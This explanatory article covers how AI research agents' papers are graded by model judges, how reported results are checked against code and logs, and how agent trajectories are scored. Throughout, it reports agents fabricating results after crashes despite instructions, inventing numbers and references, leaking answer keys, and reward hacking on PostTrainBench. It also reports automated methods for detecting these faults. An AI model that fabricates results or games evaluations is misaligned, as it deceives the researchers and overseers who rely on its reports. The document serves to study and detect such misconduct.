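Experts cannot keep up with the grading when agents write a paper in a few hours. The shadow evaluations covered two questions, while MLR-Bench has 201 topics. Many designers therefore use a model judge, an AI model that grades research outputs.

### How a model judge works

The designers first decide what the judge can see. Some judges receive only the finished paper, as most conference reviewers do. Others also receive the artifacts (the code, logs, data and result files behind the paper), so they can compare a reported accuracy with the file it should have come from.

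The judge also needs a rubric (a written list of criteria) and a scale. In MLR-Bench, the judge scores each paper from 1 to 10 on clarity, novelty, soundness and significance, and gives an overall score. The rubric describes each band of the scale. For soundness, 9–10 means that the data support the results and the results match the code, while 3–4 means that most of the experimental results are unreliable. The judge has to justify every score and is instructed not to give high scores by default.

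A model may grade the same paper differently each time, so designers often collect several reviews and combine them. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested how well an AI reviewing system finds contradictions in papers when it combines one to six reviews. The largest gain came from the second review, and accuracy was still rising at six.

Repetition removes only random error. Suppose a judge's score for a certain kind of paper is off by a fixed bias b, plus random noise with a standard deviation of σ. The typical error of an average of n scores is then:

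error = √(b² + σ²/n)

If a judge's bias (b) and the standard deviation of its random error (σ) are both 1 point, the typical error is 1.41 points with one score and 1.10 with the average of five. Averaging more scores never brings the error below 1, because a judge that overrates well-written papers by a point will still do so on average after a hundred attempts.

### Measuring agreement with people

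The simplest test of an AI judge is accuracy, the share of its accept-or-reject decisions that match a conference's. Accuracy can be misleading because conferences reject most papers. The first version of Sakana AI's reviewer, described in *The AI Scientist* (2024), matched 70% of decisions on 500 ICLR papers from 2022, but a program that rejected every paper would have matched 59%.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that the judge also accepts and the share of rejected papers that the judge also rejects. A judge that rejects everything therefore scores 50%, the same as tossing a coin, even if most of the papers were rejected. Other studies compare the judge's ratings with the average human ratings, using either the correlation or the typical difference between them.

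*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) instead compares individual criticisms from AI and human reviewers. Precision is the share of the AI reviewer's points that are correct, significant and backed by enough evidence. Recall is the share of the human reviewers' fully valid points that the AI reviewer also raised. An AI model makes these judgments for 78 papers, and the researchers checked its judgments against annotations that took expert scientists 469 hours.

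Most of these measures treat human opinion as the right answer, although human committees often disagree with each other. An AI judge can also match the human rate of agreement while making different mistakes.

### The Automated Reviewer

The AI Scientist has its own model judge, the Automated Reviewer, which reads a paper's PDF and follows the NeurIPS reviewing guidelines to produce scores, strengths, weaknesses and a decision. The underlying model, o4-mini, writes five separate reviews. Then, acting as area chair, the person who decides whether a conference accepts a paper, it combines them into one decision.

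Yamada and colleagues compared these verdicts with real ICLR decisions. As a human yardstick, they used the 2021 NeurIPS experiment with two committees.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Rejected papers it accepted | Accepted papers it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 66% | 17% | 52% |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | 69% | 45% | 17% |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 | 66% | 52% | 17% |

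The 2025 decisions came after o4-mini's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised them. Its balanced accuracy was only three points lower on these decisions than on the older ones, which suggests that memorisation helped little on the older papers.

Yamada and colleagues conclude that the Automated Reviewer performs about as well as people. Its balanced accuracy is similar, but it more often accepts undeserving papers, while people more often reject deserving ones (last two columns). Suppose 32 of 100 papers deserve acceptance, which matches ICLR's acceptance rate. At its 2025 error rates, the Automated Reviewer would accept 27 of the 32 and also 35 of the other 68, so more than half of its acceptances would be wrong. The human committee would accept about 15 of the deserving papers and 12 of the others. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is inexact because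 the two sets of papers came from different conferences.

Leniency is a serious fault in a judge of AI-written papers, since few deserve acceptance. In addition, the judge was validated on human-written papers, but Yamada and colleagues use it on AI-written ones. They conclude from its scores that The AI Scientist's papers improve with newer models and more computing. The trend is plausible, but newer models also write better prose, and the validation does not show whether the judge can tell better research from better writing.

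One AI-written paper shows why judging research is difficult for AI models. It proposed a new design for diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise, and tested it on simple two-dimensional shapes. It reported a "3.3% improvement" when its score had risen from 0.090 to 0.093, although lower scores were better. Because of a coding error, a layer meant to enlarge the input barely did so. The Automated Reviewer raised some valid concerns, such as the simplicity of the data, but Yamada and colleagues say it only partly caught the paper's real shortcomings, which took some knowledge of the field to see.

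A validation also covers only the model the researchers tested. *GUIDE* (2025) ran the earlier version of the reviewer with other models on ICLR 2025 papers. Accuracy was 41% with DeepSeek-R1 and 61% with GPT-4.1-nano. GPT-4o-mini tended to reject every paper. In *AppliedScientist* (2026), one reviewing system matched 76.2% of a venue's decisions with DeepSeek V4 Flash and 67.2% with MiniMax M2.7.

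Some model judges are strict. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an independent test, the system's own reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers the system wrote. The AI referee in the shadow evaluations never recommended acceptance.

### MLR-Bench and its judge

MLR-Judge, the grader in MLR-Bench, averages the scores of two 2025 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are both given the paper's code. Chen and colleagues asked ten experienced conference reviewers to grade AI-written papers with the same rubric and code, two reviewers to a paper. On all five criteria, the judge's scores were not significantly further from the reviewers' scores than the two reviewers' scores were from each other.

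This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a small study can easily miss a real difference, and a judge that gives every paper a middling score will be close to most human scores without being able to tell good papers from bad ones. MLR-Judge's separate scores show how little a judge may distinguish between proposals. When Claude graded research proposals from six models, it gave an overall score of exactly 8 to all 201 proposals from each of two models.

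The two judges also disagreed about which system was better. Chen and colleagues compared The AI Scientist-v2 with MLR-Agent, their own scaffold, on ten tasks. Gemini gave The AI Scientist-v2 an average of 5.0 and MLR-Agent 2.2, while Claude gave them 3.5 and 5.7. The published scores average the two judges, giving 4.25 and 3.95, which makes the systems look similar even though each judge rated a different one more than two points higher.

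MLR-Bench is best known for finding that Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported results based on synthetic or placeholder data in 8 of 10 tasks. When an experiment crashed, the agent often made up plausible results instead of reporting the failure, even when explicitly told not to. Because the finding comes from only ten tasks and an early-2025 model, it is weak evidence about today's agents.

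MLR-Judge went through the code and found more fabrications than the human reviewers did. The reviewers also had the code but mostly read the paper, and they caught some fabrications by noticing implausible numbers, such as a random-guessing baseline that scored 0.65 when it should have scored about 0.5.

### ResearchArena

The largest test of model judges on agents' papers is ResearchArena, from *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Cornell University (a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who built MLRC-Bench). They tested Claude Code (running on Opus 4.6), Codex (on GPT-5.4) and Kimi Code (on K2.5). Newer models have since replaced all three. Each agent had three attempts at each of 13 computer science topics, from compiler optimisation to privacy. In each attempt, the agent chose its own question, ran the experiments, and wrote and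 revised a paper, which produced 117 papers in total.

The researchers graded the papers in three ways:

- **Manuscript only.** The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a public tool, read each paper and scored it on ICLR's 0–10 scale. It also scored 200 human-written ICLR 2025 submissions and 102 papers from FARS, an automated research system built by the company Analemma.
- **Manuscript and artifacts.** All three agents reviewed every paper with access to its code, logs and result files, which gave 351 reviews.
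- **Human inspection.** Two of the researchers checked each paper against its artifacts.

The "recommended" column shows how often the Stanford tool's written review favoured acceptance. The tool doesn't formally accept or reject papers, so Zhang and colleagues read every review and assigned each a decision.

| Papers | Manuscript-only score | Recommended | Score with artifacts | Human reviewers' score |
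|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025, accepted | 5.59 | 76% | | 6.54 |
| ICLR 2025, rejected | 5.34 | 52% | | 5.02 |
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 41% | 4.59 | |
| FARS | 5.06 | 22% | | |
| Codex | 4.93 | 13% | 4.51 | |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 5% | 3.38 | |

On the manuscript-only scores, Claude Code's papers fall between the rejected and the accepted human papers. But the tool hardly separates those two groups, which differ by 0.25 points on its scores and 1.52 on the human reviewers'. Given the spread of scores within each group, a randomly chosen accepted paper would outscore a randomly chosen rejected one about 60% of the time with the tool and 91% of the time with the human reviewers. The 91% figure is inflated because those human scores helped decide which papers ICLR accepted, so a fresh set of reviewers would separate the groups less well.

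The tool's scores are also inconsistent with its recommendations. It scored Claude Code's papers slightly above the rejected ICLR papers, but recommended accepting them less often. Some papers that scored above 6 received a negative recommendation, and some that scored about 4.5 received a positive one.

Scores were 0.4 points lower for Codex and about 0.9 lower for the other two agents when the judges could see the artifacts. Access to the code is probably not the only reason, since the judges and the rubric also changed. The new rubric told judges to reject any paper whose numbers did not match its result files. These judges also never reviewed a human paper alongside its code, so nobody knows how many points a typical ICLR paper would have lost. Individual cases are more convincing, such as a Kimi Code paper about privacy that scored 5.3 on the manuscript alone and got 0 from all three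 judges that saw its artifacts.

### What the inspection found

Zhang and colleagues report that 31% of Claude Code's papers, 5% of Codex's and 77% of Kimi Code's both reported results that differed from the logs or result files and described a set-up that differed from the code. The study's project page, *How Far Are We From True Auto Research?*, also counts papers with only one of these mismatches, which gives much higher totals.

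| Share of each agent's 39 papers | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the results do not match | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| Only the set-up does not match | 26% | 3% | 13% |
| Neither matches | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Any mismatch | 72% | 13% | 100% |
| Fake references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Underpowered experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Planned experiments missing or changed | 18% | 21% | 33% |

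Some of these faults are minor. A set-up mismatch may be one training setting that differs between the text and the code, and most of the "fake" references were real papers with the wrong authors or venue. Other faults are serious. One Claude Code paper claimed results on 87 test programs when its files covered only 20. The code for a Kimi Code paper contained target results and added random variation to them to produce the paper's "measurements".

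An underpowered paper has too few datasets, models or seeds to support its claims, or presents itself as only a pilot study. Codex's fabrication rate was low partly because it attempted less, planning an average of 5.7 experiments per paper, compared with 10.6 for Claude Code and 13.2 for Kimi Code. Kimi Code planned the most experiments but spent the least time, averaging 4.1 hours per paper compared with 13 for Claude Code.

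Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference. They tested whether computing power was limiting the agents by rerunning Codex on the eight topics that need GPUs, using faster H100 processors. The average score with artifacts was 4.26, compared with 4.50 on the original hardware, and the difference was not statistically significant. They concluded that the bottleneck is experiment design. That is reasonable for Codex, which planned small studies anyway, but they did not rerun the other two agents.

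### Why the judges get it wrong

**AI judges reward polish.** The Stanford tool scored Codex's papers higher on GPU-heavy topics (5.16) than on the others (4.55), while the judges that saw the artifacts scored the two groups almost equally (4.50 and 4.53). Zhang and colleagues attribute this to vision and language being well-established fields, where agents can easily write a paper that looks right, although the experiments are harder to run correctly.

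**Model judges give too much credit for honest failure.** Both kinds treated a negative result as a sign of honesty and counted it as a strength, which human reviewers would not do. Only four of Codex's papers scored 6 or more with the Stanford tool, and three of those have titles that call the work a pilot or a failed attempt. One tested 12 questions and scored 6.3, well above the average for accepted ICLR papers. Punishing honest failure would be worse, since it would give agents a reason to fabricate results. A rubric can avoid both problems by scoring honesty separately from the size of the contribution.

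**They miss earlier work.** The Stanford tool searched the literature less well than the other judges and gave higher novelty scores.

**AI judges can have the same weaknesses as the AI authors they evaluate.** Kimi Code fabricated the most as an author and flagged the fewest fabrications as a judge. The table shows the average score each judge gave each agent's papers when the judge had access to the artifacts.

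| Judge | Claude Code's papers | Codex's papers | Kimi Code's papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Codex | 2.9 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Kimi Code | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.0 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the variation to how strict each judge is, and Kimi Code did not favour its own papers. But Codex was the only judge to rank Codex first. This could be favouritism, or it could be because Codex found the most fabricated results, and Claude Code's papers contained far more of them than Codex's did. The scores alone are not enough to tell which.

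Planted errors measure more directly what judges miss. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) inserted 357 errors into 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from a typo to an abstract that contradicts the paper. They also had the judges review clean copies to count false alarms. With the same one-sentence instruction, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. A 978-line prompt raised Claude to 53.3% and Gemini to 37.3% but barely changed GPT-5.5's result.

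The Stanford tool, which Zubeldia and colleagues ran only on the astrophysics papers, found 40.7% of the errors. Two small models trained specifically on reviewing found almost none, even in machine learning, their own field. False-alarm rates were below 10% for most systems, so a judge's specific objections deserve attention, but a lack of objections is weak evidence that a paper is sound. The test covers only errors that someone can point to in the text, not novelty or significance.

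### What model judges are good for

Model judges are practical to use on every paper. ResearchArena's 351 reviews would have taken experts months, and a test with several runs per agent and question quickly produces that many papers. Judges can also apply the same rubric to each paper and read logs that a busy reviewer would skip. Zhang and colleagues checked the integrity problems that Codex and Claude Code had raised and found that most were valid. Some model judges also run the code.

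Combining judges from different companies also helps, because their errors are less likely to overlap. Zubeldia and colleagues' reviewer, Skepthical, uses models from three companies and also checks equations, numbers and citations with separate tools. It found 70.6% of the astrophysics errors, more than any other system, but on the machine learning papers it did no better than GPT-5.5 with the detailed prompt.

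Calibration adjusts a judge's scores to match human grades on a sample of papers, which can correct for how strict the judge is. On the same 117 papers, Codex gave an average score of 2.9 and Kimi Code gave 5.7, so a raw score of 5 is high for Codex but below average for Kimi Code. Subtracting each judge's average removes that difference. All three judges then agree that Kimi Code's papers are the weakest, but they still disagree about whether Claude Code's or Codex's are the best.

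Rescaling an AI judge's scores does not make it better at telling papers apart. Multiplying the Stanford tool's scores by about six would widen its 0.25-point gap between accepted and rejected papers to match the 1.52-point gap in human reviewers' scores. But the spread within each group would also grow sixfold, and an accepted paper would still outscore a rejected one only 60% of the time. Raising the acceptance threshold is similarly limited, because it would reject more good papers along with the weak ones.

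Calibration also cannot make up for missing evidence. A fabricated number in a well-written paper looks the same as a real one, so a judge that reads only the manuscript would benefit more from access to the artifacts than from better-calibrated scores.

The human-graded sample should also consist of the kind of paper that the judge will grade. ICLR submissions are a poor substitute for agents' papers, which combine fluent writing with unusual faults such as invented results. Experts would have to grade a new sample of agents' papers whenever the agents or the judge changed substantially. This would take far less of their time than grading everything, but it would still depend on the scarce experts whom model judges are supposed to replace.

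## How are reported results checked against what was run?

A judge with access to an agent's artifacts must choose among checks that differ in the effort they take and the faults they can find. Looking up one number in a log takes seconds, while rebuilding an experiment from scratch can take weeks.

### Five checks on one invented paper

Suppose an agent tests a program for the position problem that moves promising documents to the front. Its paper reports 68% accuracy with the program, 61% with the best existing fix and 55% with the documents in their original order. The paper has three faults:

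- **A mismatched number.** In the experiment that the paper describes, the program scored 64%. The 68% comes from an easier test with ten documents instead of twenty.
- **A leaked answer key.** The data file marks the document that contains the answer, and the program reads that mark. Without it, the program would score 56%.
- **A baseline never run.** The agent copied the 61% from another paper, which used a different model.

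An auditor could apply five checks, starting with the cheapest:

1. **Trace each number to a log.** The 68% turns out to belong to the ten-document test, and no run produced the 61%. The leak stays hidden, because the log really does contain 64%.
2. **Compare the method with the code.** Reading the program reveals the leak, and the auditor finds no code for the existing fix. The code cannot show that 68% is the wrong number.
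3. **Re-run the code.** The program scores 64% again, which exposes the 68%. The leak works as well the second time as the first, so a wrong procedure gives a reproducible number. The missing baseline shows up only if the auditor looks for a run behind every row. A script that rebuilds the table from saved figures will print the 61% as expected.
4. **Re-run with new seeds.** The auditor draws new sets of wrong documents and gets scores between 63% and 65%. The 64% was therefore not a lucky draw, but the leak survives this check too.
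5. **Reimplement the study independently.** Somebody who has only the paper writes a new program and runs it alongside the existing fix. The new program scores 56%, so the main result collapses. The auditor still doesn't know why, since a misread description could have the same effect. Finding the leak takes someone who reads the original code.

The first two checks need no experiments. Re-running takes about as much compute as the paper's final runs did, and repeating it with new seeds multiplies that amount. Reimplementation also takes the time of someone able to do it.

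### Right number, wrong run

The first check can be automated by searching the agent's files for every number in the paper, but this misses most unsupported results, as Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beyond fabrication*. They labelled 211 reported results by hand, from 18 papers that agents had written for *Into the Unknown*, and found that 53 had no proper support. Only six of these were missing from the agent's files. The other 47 were real values from the wrong experiment, metric or run. For example, one paper reported a standard deviation as an error rate, and another reported 1.57 as a cost multiplier when the matching entry was a time of 1.57 seconds. A plain search accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers, depending on the sample.

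Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels on the matching value in the files. It then tries nearby false values, such as 0.4593 instead of 0.4583, and certifies the number only if the true value matches better than all of them. The annotators agreed with 78 of its 85 certificates. But most of the numbers it did not certify were also sound, so a missing certificate is a reason to look further, not a sign of misconduct.

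A language model given the same evidence accepted 95% of the sound numbers but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted seven of the unsupported ones. On claims that Alfaqeeh and colleagues had not used for any tuning, the two methods agreed on 52 certificates, of which 51 were right. Using the checker first and the model on what remains would leave fewer numbers for people to check.

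### Right number, wrong procedure

*Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a paper's numbers can be reproduced even though the code follows a different procedure from the one described. The study audited 96 code repositories made by an automated research system, each with its report. Re-running the code reproduced the reported figures in 33 of them, but in eight of those 33 the code did not match the report. ReAgent, the study's auditing system, caught seven of these eight mismatches by reading the code. In another audit case, the report credited an improvement to one statistical technique, but the evaluation code used a different one.

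Code reading also produces errors. The researchers manually found 28 repositories whose reports did not match their code, including seven that leaked test data or answers. ReAgent's reading stage flagged 23 of the 28, along with 16 of the 68 sound repositories. An earlier auditing method, adapted for comparison, flagged all 28 but also 66 of the 68 sound ones, so its warnings barely distinguished the two groups.

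In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues at Google (2026) applied two checks to 75 papers from five research systems. A language model compared each method section with the code, and a program re-ran the submitted solution to see whether its score reproduced. The two checks can give different results. For one system, DeepScientist, 11 of 12 scores reproduced, but only 5 of 15 method descriptions matched the code.

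The audit also found that only 5 of 12 scores in the AI Scientist-v2's papers could be reproduced. In four of the seven failures, the model that wrote the paper had seen results from every stage of the search and reported a score from another version of the solution. One paper reported 25.39 for a selected solution that scored 22.79. In a third system, AutoResearchClaw, the agent that wrote the paper never saw the solution's logic. It invented names and descriptions for the algorithm, and 3 of its 15 papers matched their code.

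These faults are avoidable. ScientistOne, the Google team's own system, attaches a source to each claim as it drafts the paper. All 12 of its scores could be reproduced, and 14 of its 15 method descriptions matched what was run. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) report in *ScientistTwo* that papers from a newer Google system pass the same integrity checks. As more systems pass, these audits will distinguish less between them, and the remaining differences will lie in what the experiments mean.

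### Referees who read and referees who run

In *A Society of AI Scientists* (2026), Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues let 936 agents in 35 laboratories publish and review one another's work for twelve weeks. Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026) describes a journal that one laboratory's agents founded in the final week. The journal handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each.

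Referees who saw only the text were poor at telling a broken paper from a repaired one. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. The corrected versions serve the same purpose as the control twins in tests with planted answers, and the referees nearly failed this test. A referee who objected to two-thirds of the drafts at random would have almost the same record.

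Ahmad and colleagues also tested 21 text-only judge set-ups on papers with scrambled words. A judge that responds to a paper's argument should score the paper well above a jumble of the same words, but all 21 failed this basic check.

A guest editor wrote scripts to test 276 of the referees' criticisms and ran them on the data that came with the papers. Of the 156 criticisms that the referees had called major, 77 (49%) overturned the paper's headline conclusion, as did 24 (20%) of the 120 minor ones. The referees' labels were therefore somewhat informative, but running the scripts gave clearer answers, because no one could tell from the reviews alone which criticisms would overturn a conclusion.

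Reading the code also worked quickly. When an outage stopped the referees, the agent acting as editor inspected the code of three waiting submissions and found a gap between code and claim in each within 15 minutes:

- a program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key
- a prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover
- a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer

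The editor's warning prompted another agent to check its own paper within two minutes. It found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment and withdrew the paper from the journal. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant. The original figure could have been reproducible, so rerunning the experiment might not have exposed the leak.

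These are small samples from one community of agents, about two-thirds of which used Claude models. It was also easier for referees to run the code because most studies used open models of at most 14 billion parameters, so the experiments needed little compute.

### When a re-run fails

Many studies are hard to re-run, and a failed attempt is often weak evidence that the result is false. Shen and colleagues started with 188 repositories and dropped 79 because the data or trained models were unavailable. In one they kept, the file that should have held the trained model was a web page. The part of the code that still ran gave 30.66 instead of the reported 32.24, and they recorded the result as blocked rather than wrong.

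*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes an audit of 36 conference papers. Before it began, each paper's authors listed the script behind each table or figure, its running time and how closely a re-run should match. An AI agent then checked 133 results. Of the 85 unsuccessful checks, 68 required nothing from the authors, for reasons such as private data or a run too long for the conference's budget. Three of the 48 successful checks still needed a clarification or repair. Human reviewers approved 20 requests to authors and eventually closed them all, although some results remained only partly reproduced.

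Auditors also make mistakes. Dong and colleagues describe a reproduction project at another conference that had to withdraw an accusation because its auditors had compared running times in different units.

Agents' papers may be easier to check because designers can require agents to save everything, though developers often don't. Ding and colleagues found that 83% of 24 research systems had released code, but only 38% had released the seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Small studies can also include the check from the start. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes a system, with all computing done on a laptop, in which a reviewer from a different model family re-runs the study from its records before the agent revises the paper.

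Independent reimplementation remains the least common check, and the evidence on whether agents could take it over is old. *AI for Auto-Research* reports that agents fell far short of people on PaperBench, a 2025 test of reimplementing published studies.

### Chance and tolerance

Re-running an experiment with its original seed can reproduce a lucky result exactly. Suppose a new method is no better than the baseline, and its scores have a standard deviation of 1 point across seeds. An agent that tries five seeds and reports the best will report an average gain of about 1.2 points, which would disappear if the method were re-run on enough fresh seeds and the scores averaged.

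Fresh seeds also mean that no re-run will match exactly, so the auditor has to decide how large a difference to accept. Meng and colleagues ran each task's scoring program five times and set:

tolerance = max(1%, 3σ / |s̄|)

Here s̄ is the average of the five scores and σ is their standard deviation. If the average is 60 and the standard deviation is 0.1, the second term is 0.5%, so the 1% minimum applies and a paper's reported score may be off by 0.6 points. If the standard deviation is 1, the tolerance rises to 5%, or 3 points. A paper that exaggerates its score by 2 points fails the audit in the first case and passes in the second. Meng and colleagues did not re-run one task because part of its score depends on the computer's speed.

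A tolerance can be so strict that it rejects correct results. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites an expert review that found this problem in numerical tests from SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems. Dong and colleagues let authors state the tolerance, which makes sense because authors know their experiments. But authors can then choose a generous one, so somebody should check that the stated range matches the spread of results across seeds.

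### Reproducible and still misread

The Society study shows that recomputing results can miss errors in how they are interpreted. Agents that recomputed headline findings from the saved files reproduced every claim they tested. Yet Maier reports that, of 552 abstracts with a null result, 68% treated the lack of a statistically significant effect as proof that no effect existed. This is a mistake because a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. Agents also once plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement, and re-running that analysis on the saved data would produce the same plot.

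*TruthInsightBench* tries to grade this last step, from results to claim. Its 40 tasks come from published studies in ten sciences, but the agent sees only a neutral goal and the data. An AI judge then examines the agent's code, results and report and scores each claim on 29 items, giving full, half or no credit for each. Analyses that the agent proposed but did not run earn no credit. The score depends mainly on how well the evidence supports the agent's own claim, so a sound finding can score well even if the original researchers never reported it.

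Four scaffolds attempted the tasks with the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table shows the share of available points that their claims earned.

| What the judge looks for | Points | Share earned |
|---|---|---|
| A chain from data through analysis to claim that others can verify | 45 | 78–81% |
| A claim that adds something to earlier literature | 10 | 83–87% |
| A stated test that could overturn the claim | 5 | 29–33% |
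| Controls, such as data with no signal or a rival explanation | 15 | 11–16% |
| Stability under new seeds, samples or methods | 15 | 9–14% |
| Confirmation on independent data | 10 | Under 1% |

The agents' reported numbers would mostly match their logs, but the agents rarely tried to disprove their own conclusions. In one chemistry task, the data produce sharp spikes that look like a new physical effect but may come from the method used to interpolate between measurements. Re-running the agent's code would reproduce the spikes, so only a second method could show whether they are real.

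This weakness does not show in the overall scores. A task's score is 60% of the quality of the agent's best claim plus 20% of its second best, with up to 10 points for producing several adequate claims and up to 10 for matching the hidden study's findings. Claims that the agent's own results contradict lower the score by up to 10 points. Claude Code came first with an average of 60.3, of which 44.6 points out of a possible 80 came from the quality of its claims and the rest from the bonuses. The lowest of the four scored 58.4, and the differences were not statistically significant.

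The low scores for controls may not apply to stronger models, because they come from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a mid-range model that ran with its reasoning mode off. Each scaffold had one attempt per task, and some tasks had no second dataset for confirming claims. The judge is also a mid-range model and has not yet been compared with human experts, so its verdicts on whether a control was adequate are less certain than a re-run score. However, re-running cannot show whether a control was adequate.

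## Can the conduct of research be graded?

The agents in TruthInsightBench rarely tried to disprove their own conclusions. Habits like this show up in the trajectory, the full record of an agent's steps. Some designers now grade trajectories, judging how the agent worked separately from what it found.

### Why a correct finding is not enough

Suppose the program that moves promising documents to the front raises accuracy by 1 point on average, and that scores have a standard deviation of 1 point across seeds. A careful agent runs 16 seeds with the program and 16 without, and claims an improvement only if the difference is significant at the 5% level. A careless agent runs each version once and reports whichever scored higher.

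| | Reports the improvement | Misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Careful agent | About 80% of the time | About 20% |
| Careless agent | 76% | 24% |

A grader who checks only the conclusion would rate the two agents almost equally. But the careful agent's study is still sound when it misses the effect and reports a null result, while luck plays a large part when the careless agent is right. If the program had no effect, the careless agent would still claim an improvement half the time, compared with about one time in 40 for the careful agent.

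### What a grader can look for

| Good conduct | A possible measure |
|---|---|
| States a hypothesis before testing it | Share of hypotheses written down before the first run that tests them |
| Uses adequate controls and seeds | Share of claimed gains with a baseline the agent ran itself, and seeds run as a share of seeds needed |
| Responds to contrary evidence | Share of contradicted hypotheses that the agent revised, dropped or explained |
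| Abandons dead ends | Share of runs spent on an idea after the results had ruled it out |
| Uses its budget well | Time and money left over, and the share spent on exploring, testing and writing |
| Discloses failed runs | Share of failed runs in the log that the paper mentions |

A program can count seeds and spending, but somebody has to decide what counts as a hypothesis or a contradiction. Context also matters, because dropping an idea is sometimes a mistake, as when agents in the shadow evaluations gave up promising hypotheses after tiny tests. These measures of conduct work even when nobody knows the answer, whereas FIRE-Bench's error stages start from a wrong answer and look for its cause.

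*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) measured some of these habits on eight kinds of scientific task, from running molecular simulations to identifying unknown ions in a solution. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in each trajectory as, for example, hypotheses, tests or evidence, and linked the steps that depended on each other. The agent gathered a result but didn't use it in 68% of trajectories, and stated a hypothesis without designing a test for it in 53%. It revised a belief after a result refuted it in only 26%. On a sample of 25 trajectories, Claude's labels matched people's 95.7% of the time, while people's labels matched each other's 92.6% of the time.

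The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all more than a year old. It is also hard to know how bad 68% is without the same count for human scientists. Agents ignored evidence most often (82%) in procedural tasks such as simulations, where they also succeeded most often, probably because a fixed procedure leaves little to revise.

### The case for reading logs

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a score means little until somebody has examined how the agent got it. A shortcut or a faulty test can make the score too high or too low. An agent that does well in a test may fail in real use, and a good result can hide harmful steps.

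Their case study is a customer-service test in which agents deal with simulated airline passengers. Model judges searched the logs for answers that the test had unfairly marked wrong, and the researchers checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, such as answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy. Across 13 models, agents solved an average of 20.8% of the tasks five times out of five, or 40.0% when the faulty tasks were excluded. This implies that agents reliably solved fewer than 2% of the faulty tasks.

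Kirgis and colleagues argue that better tests would not remove the need to examine logs, because nobody can foresee every shortcut an agent will find. Results alone are also not enough, because a test exists to predict what the agent will do elsewhere, and a success that depends on a quirk of the test predicts little. Logs matter even more in open-ended research, where there may be no score to correct.

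### Open-Endedness Bench

The most detailed attempt to turn research logs into scores comes from Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Endedness Bench*. Their software receives the agent's actions, the results those actions returned, the notes the agent wrote and a file of the task's rules. It never receives an answer key or the final score. Grading takes four steps:

1. Code converts the log into a common format.
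2. A model judge, usually GLM-5.3, picks out statements, such as predictions, and actions, such as checks. It must quote the log for each one, and code discards any quote that does not appear there word for word.
3. The judge answers narrow questions, such as whether a certain check tests a certain prediction. It answers each question three times, and the majority wins.
4. Code links statements to actions and counts the links.

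An agent earns nothing for a statement alone, because only the result of an action can support or refute it. Most scores are the number of opportunities the agent took divided by the number it had. There are four scores, each from 0 to 1:

- **Evidence:** do the agent's beliefs rest on results it has seen?
- **Experiment:** do its checks settle something it wrote down, and does it draw conclusions from its runs?
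- **Revision:** does it repair or explain ideas that the evidence contradicted?
- **No reward hacking:** 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of times the agent manipulated the evaluation, for example by training on test questions.

In one run, 33 of 59 checks changed the standing of a stated idea, and the agent drew a lasting conclusion from 30 of 62 experiments. Its experiment score was the average of these two fractions, 0.52. The agent dealt with all three of its contradicted ideas, but Shi and colleagues gave it no revision score because they require at least five opportunities for revision.

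One study graded 119 existing runs from three contests: the nanoGPT speedrun, a chip-design test, and PostTrainBench, where agents have ten hours to improve a small language model. Each contest has a fixed metric, but the grading software doesn't use it, so the method should carry over to open-ended tasks. These runs do not test that.

### How well the grader works

PostTrainBench's auditors ruled on 90 of its runs and judged 11 to be cheating. Shi and colleagues' grader flagged 10 of those 11, missing one because the script that built the training data was never logged. The grader also flagged 13 runs that the auditors had not ruled to be cheating. Some of these flags may be correct, because the grader also penalises other tricks, such as rerunning a recipe with different seeds and keeping the best result. The comparison shows that the grader catches most of the cheating that auditors find,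 but it does not show that the other flags are correct.

The other three scores have no such outside check, but Shi and colleagues measured how much all four vary. The table shows the average difference between two scores on PostTrainBench.

| What differs | Evidence | Experiment | Revision | No reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the judge grades one record twice | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
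| A second run by the same agent | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| The model behind the agent | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

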